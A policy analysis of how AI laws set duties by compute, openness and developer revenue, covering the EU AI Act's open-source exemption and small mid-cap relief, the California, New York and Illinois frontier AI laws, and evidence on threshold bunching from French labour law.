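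Developers seldom mention the Act when they publish. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million descriptions of models, data sets and applications on Hugging Face and found 1,394 relevant references to the Act. One developer wrote that its license was meant to support open use while ensuring compliance with the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that others don't mention it because they rely on the open-source exemption, but haven't tested this. Many would be wrong to rely on it, because a model without any license fails the exemption's first condition, and earlier research cited in the paper found that only about 38% of models on the site declared a machine-readable license.

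In the clearest case of a developer citing the Act in a release decision, however, Stability AI retired two older open image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly to prepare for the Act's requirements and partly to simplify its range of models.

Meta's restriction on European companies followed its July 2024 announcement that it would withhold models that process images as well as text from the EU. Meta said regulation there was unpredictable, although its dispute with regulators at the time was mainly about data protection. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market but another company builds the model into a product sold there, that company takes on the provider's duties instead of the developer. A developer can therefore shed more duties by excluding the EU market than by meeting the open-source conditions.

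### Open and below the threshold

A developer has the lightest obligations if its model is both open and below 10^25 FLOP. If the model crosses that threshold, the developer loses the documentation waiver and takes on the systemic-risk duties, so its obligations increase slightly more than they would for a closed model.

The difference is probably small. In the earlier hypothetical example, where complying cost €10 million, a developer stopped at the threshold if it would otherwise have used up to 1.5 times that much compute. Adding €400,000 for an open model's documentation raises that limit only to 1.51 times. The €10 million figure may be too high for a large company. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage estimated that a company already taking reasonable precautions would need at most three more employees to meet nearly all of the draft's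 systemic-risk provisions. If those employees cost €1 million in total, the limit would be about 1.16 times the threshold for a closed model and 1.19 times for an open one.

Open developers might also respond more strongly because a company that gives its model away may earn less from making it more capable, and so lose less by training a smaller one. If extra compute were worth only a quarter as much to an open developer as in the original example, the developer would stop at the threshold even if it would otherwise have used twice that much. The open models already below the threshold are weak evidence for this prediction, because their developers have other reasons to keep them small.

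### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that offers a model only through an API, a connection to its own servers, can add safeguards or shut the model down when something goes wrong. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market. For an open model, a recall would remove the official download page but not the copies on other people's computers. Stability AI's retired image generators still work for anyone who kept a copy.

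Suppose a flaw in a model causes €1 million of harm a month. If the developer finds the flaw after two months and shuts down the API, the harm totals €2 million. If the weights are public and people keep using them for two years, the total is €24 million. A developer should therefore test an open model more thoroughly before release, all else being equal. According to *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025), researchers have called for more caution in publishing models with significant potential for misuse.

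Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the EU AI Act struggles to match duties to risk because it also treats open source and small businesses as "basically untouchable". The draft code of practice he reviewed would have required some developers to have staff attack a model to find weaknesses before offering it through an API, but would have exempted developers who published the same model's weights. Brundage called this backwards, because a developer offering a model through an API can still intervene after release. His criticism concerned a draft for models with systemic risk, and the Act itself does not exempt open models in that class.

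For models below the compute threshold, hidden risk comes mainly from the threshold itself, which leaves them unassessed. A closed model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't need a systemic-risk assessment either, so removing the open-source exemption would produce more paperwork without requiring developers to look for dangerous abilities. Publishing an unassessed model does make the consequences harder to reverse.

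The missing paperwork still matters because technical documentation includes test results and the compute used in training, which could help officials find a dangerous model or notice developers clustering below the threshold. The developer of an open-source model must cooperate if the Commission asks questions, but it may not have kept these records. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need a representative there whom officials could contact.

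Defenders of the exemption can reply that outsiders don't need a company's documents if they can examine the model itself. Anyone can test published weights without the developer's permission, including with the safeguards removed. This is an advantage over a closed model, whose developer decides how much access to give.

However, researchers can't find every problem by examining a model's weights. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse point to audits that found pornography and harmful stereotypes in open image data sets. Researchers could do those audits because the data was public, but the exemption doesn't require developers to publish their data. Outside testing also usually begins after release, when developers can still use the findings to improve the next model but can't remove the copies of the current one.

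A more cautious developer could first offer a model through an API, let outsiders test it, and publish the weights if the testers found no serious problems. But the model would not count as open source during the trial, so the developer would have to prepare the documentation that it could have avoided by publishing the weights on the first day.

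## Revenue and size thresholds that exempt smaller developers

Lawmakers can also give small developers lighter duties. Frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois set duties based on how much computing power a developer used and how much revenue it earned. A developer with a very large model but annual revenue of $500 million or less has only a few of the duties. No developer is known to have held down its revenue to stay in this group. The best evidence on how companies respond to size thresholds comes from French labor law.

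### Who the three state laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies or people that directly or indirectly control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner.

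Illinois copied these tests in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended act replaces this spending test with California's revenue test.

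| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, later amended | 6 July 2026 |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Compute line | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue line, with affiliates | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
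| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York, unlike California, exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research. New York also limits its law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The tests are otherwise so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard. A developer would gain little by moving from one of these states to another.

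Congress could override all three laws, but as of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done so. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order cannot repeal a state statute. Illinois would let developers comply with equivalent federal rules instead of its own, but only if those rules also required independent audits.

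### What applies below $500 million

| Duty | Large frontier developer | Smaller frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each released model's intended uses, languages and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments in that report | Yes | No |
| Published safety framework | Yes | No |
| Regular summaries of risk from internal use | Yes | No |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
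| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California and Illinois only, with an anonymous internal channel | California and Illinois only, without the channel |
| Annual independent audit | Illinois only, from 2028 | No |

A smaller developer must therefore tell the public which languages its model supports, but doesn't have to say whether it tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons. If it never releases the model, it doesn't have to publish even the short report.

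In Illinois, some of the remaining duties are also hard to enforce. The act's main penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers. A smaller developer has to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the penalty section sets no fine for failing to do so.

California lawmakers raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million in an earlier draft to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Frontier developers with revenue between those figures got lighter duties without changing anything. Lawmakers also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who counts as a covered developer. The state's technology department will instead recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027, and the Legislature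 will decide whether to adopt them.

### Three developers under the same tests

The figures in these cases are invented.

| | Established lab | Well-funded newcomer | Foreign open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Revenue, with affiliates | $20 billion | $40 million | $3 billion |
| Status | Large frontier developer | Smaller frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
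| What it escapes | Duties for its smaller models | Framework, risk summaries and audits | Everything |

The established lab must meet every duty for its largest model. Suppose it then distills that model into a smaller one, using 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The smaller model is not a frontier model, so the lab can release it without a report, and the laws only encourage the lab to report incidents involving it. The original RAISE Act would probably have covered this model because, according to JD Supra, that version included models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. At the earlier price of about $11 million per 10^25 FLOP, this one would have cost about $33 million.

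The newcomer has raised $4 billion from investors and spent about $220 million of it on its final training run. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so the newcomer is in the lower tier. New York's original spending test would have classed it as a large developer because it spent more than twice the $100 million limit on computing. The first version of the law was written to cover this kind of company, but the amendment exempted it from most of the law.

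The newcomer's status could change if one of its investors controls it. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates could include major investors. A technology company with a 60% stake and billions in revenue would almost certainly put the newcomer in the upper tier, but a fund with 10% and no special rights probably would not. Cases in between are uncertain because neither the California nor the Illinois definition explains what counts as control.

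The foreign developer is exempt because it falls below the compute threshold, so its $3 billion of revenue makes no difference. Some real models also fall below it, including DeepSeek-V3, whose training used about a thirtieth of the compute set by the state threshold.

If the foreign developer trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, its revenue would put it in the upper tier. An independent company that gave away a similar model and earned little would be in the lower tier. Both would owe a report, because publishing the weights would count as deployment. California's law does not exempt foreign companies, although the state might struggle to collect a fine from one with no American office. Developers of open models may also know little about what happens after release. The agreement on which New York's governor signed the RAISE Act lets a developer explain the limits of its knowledge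 when it reports an incident with a model that someone else modified (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labor laws have applied to firms with 50 or more employees. A firm that reached that size had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers, and prepare a formal plan before large layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied the effects in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007.

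They found a sharp drop at the threshold, with more than twice as many manufacturing firms reporting 49 employees as 50. To estimate the cost, they used a model in which better managers run larger firms. Some managers who would otherwise have hired a few more people stop at 49, while those with much larger firms accept the cost of the regulations. They estimated that the burden on firms above the threshold was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor. For a firm with 60 workers, that is about the pay of 1.4 additional workers.

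"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" estimates that French labor rules that start at 50 employees cost 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The total depends heavily on wages because, in the model, rigid wages turn part of the cost into unemployment. The evidence that firms bunched at 49 employees is much stronger than the evidence for either estimate of the national cost.

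Researchers also dispute whether the firms that reported 49 employees were really that small. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) compared the headcounts that firms declared with payroll records and concluded that the drop mainly reflected under-reporting. If so, many firms only claimed to have stayed small, and the law did less damage to growth than the bunching suggests. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own figures could likewise mistake under-reporting for limited growth.

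### Could a developer manage its revenue?

An AI developer has less reason to stop at $500 million than a French firm had to stop at 49 employees. Suppose the upper tier costs an extra $5 million a year and the developer earns 20 cents of profit on each additional dollar of sales. Holding revenue at $500 million would pay only if it would otherwise have been below $525 million:

0.20 × ($525 million − $500 million) = $5 million

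A company whose sales double every year would pass through that range in less than four weeks. If it wanted to stay under the threshold, changing how it records its sales would be cheaper than giving them up. There are also so few frontier developers that there may never be enough companies near the threshold to show bunching.

The affiliate rule blocks the simplest way to get under the revenue threshold, which is to split revenue between companies. If a developer with $700 million in revenue moved its sales team into a separate company with the same owners, the law would add the two companies' revenue together. Moving the model to a subsidiary or a foreign parent would fail for the same reason.

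Licensing is harder to block. Suppose customers pay $800 million a year to use a lab's model, and running it costs $350 million. If the lab sells access itself, its gross revenue is $800 million. If an independent cloud company sells access, pays the running costs and passes on the remaining $450 million, the lab's revenue falls below the threshold but its profit is unchanged. This would be regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense. The state could argue that the lab was still the real seller, but the definitions contain no rule for counting such sales. Cloud companies already sell other firms' models for ordinary commercial reasons, so such a deal would not by itself show avoidance.

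Delaying sales can keep a lab under a revenue threshold for a year at most. A lab heading for $510 million in annual revenue could move $30 million of December contracts into January and report $480 million, but it would then start the new year with $30 million already booked.

Fast growth creates a larger gap, even if the lab doesn't plan it. If a lab earns $100 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028, it stays in the lower tier until January 2029 because the law uses the previous year's revenue. Illinois then gives it another 90 days before the audit requirement begins. Its model could reach millions of users in the meantime.

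A state may also struggle to check a developer's claim that it is small. Illinois requires large developers to disclose their owners, including anyone with 5% or more of a privately held company. This information would help officials decide whose revenue to count, but a developer that considers itself small doesn't have to provide it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, uses New York City's hiring law as an example of what can go wrong when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them.

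### How the EU moved its size notch

The EU AI Act gives small and medium-sized companies some relief, and its 2026 amendment extended much of it to "small mid-caps". Under the European Commission's *Definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025), a company in this group must employ fewer than 750 people. It must also keep its yearly turnover to €150 million at most or, as Portugal Global reports, its assets to €129 million at most. Under the older rules, a company that grew beyond 250 employees faced the obligations of a large enterprise. Portugal Global, citing the Commission's plans, calls this a "cliff-edge" that can discourage growth.

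Small mid-caps can now use simplified technical documentation and scale their quality-management systems to their size. They also get priority access to the AI Office's regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under supervision. Unlike the American revenue threshold, this relief leaves the main duties in place; a small company's CV-ranking tool, for example, is still classified as high-risk.

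Companies that break most of the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones. European Union law now applies the lower figure to small mid-caps as well, so the maximum fine now jumps when a company outgrows the small mid-cap category.

| Company outgrows its category at | Maximum fine just below | Maximum fine just above |
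|---|---|---|
| €50 million turnover, before the amendment | €1.5 million | €15 million |
| €150 million turnover, now | €4.5 million | €15 million |

These figures assume that the company also exceeds the asset limit. The reform reduced the jump from tenfold to about threefold, but moved it to larger companies. EUbusiness reports that about 38,000 of the EU's 43,420 large companies became small mid-caps. European Family Businesses' *Small Mid-Caps (SMCs)* reports that negotiators on a separate package agreed in June 2026 to raise the limits again, to 1,000 employees and €200 million in turnover. The AI Act still refers to the 2025 definition.

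One form of EU relief has stricter ownership rules than the American laws. Small and medium-sized companies can simplify parts of their quality-management systems only if they have no "partner" or "linked" enterprises. A 25% stake is generally enough to make another company a partner, with exceptions for investors such as venture capital funds. A European start-up could therefore lose this benefit because of a minority shareholder that would not count as an affiliate in California.

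### Is a small developer a smaller risk?

Compliance has fixed costs, which are hardest on small companies. If a safety framework, risk summaries and an audit cost $5 million a year, they would take 0.05% of the revenue of a lab earning $10 billion and 25% of the revenue of one earning $20 million. Imposing these costs on every lab could protect the largest ones from new competitors. For a related reason, the California Legislature says in its findings that it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

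A small company behind the frontier is already exempt under the compute threshold. The revenue threshold matters only for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which costs about $110 million in chip time at the earlier price. Such a company may have little revenue, but it isn't short of money. Few developers have trained a model that large while earning so little, so the revenue exemption protects few companies and leaves few models with lighter duties.

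Those models could still be dangerous. A model's ability to help someone attack a power grid doesn't depend on how much its developer earned last year. Low revenue can mean few users and so fewer chances for misuse, but not if anyone can download the model for free. A young company may also have weaker security than an established one. The Legislature acknowledges in another finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it may then need to pass more laws.

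Bommasani and colleagues call generic thresholds based on developer size "generally undesirable". They cite DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model, and note that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by measures such as headcount. Such thresholds can also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids covering those companies because a retailer with $50 billion in sales has no duties unless it trains a frontier model. However, its size threshold can still exclude small developers of influential models, although the Assembly committee's analysis says the bill seeks to implement their report's recommendations.

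The report recommends choosing a threshold that matches the law's purpose. A revenue test makes sense for protecting start-ups. Lawmakers could base the threshold on a model's capabilities to prevent misuse, or on its number of users to limit widespread harm. The report also cites the American rule that subjects banks with at least $250 billion in assets to stricter supervision. Silicon Valley Bank was below that threshold when it failed, with about $209 billion in assets.

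Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate the developer as an entity would keep a company-level test but measure spending on AI research. The newcomer would be covered once it spent $1 billion a year on research, their illustrative threshold, even if it had no sales. Duties would apply to how the company manages its research and security as a whole, so it couldn't escape them by keeping each model small. It might instead stay under the threshold by classifying research as product engineering or paying an independent partner to do it. A spending test would also miss a company that built a dangerous model for less than the threshold.

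Lawmakers could also keep the revenue threshold for audits and detailed frameworks, whose cost burdens small companies most. Every frontier developer would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments, since a company that has just spent $220 million on a training run can afford to test the resulting model.
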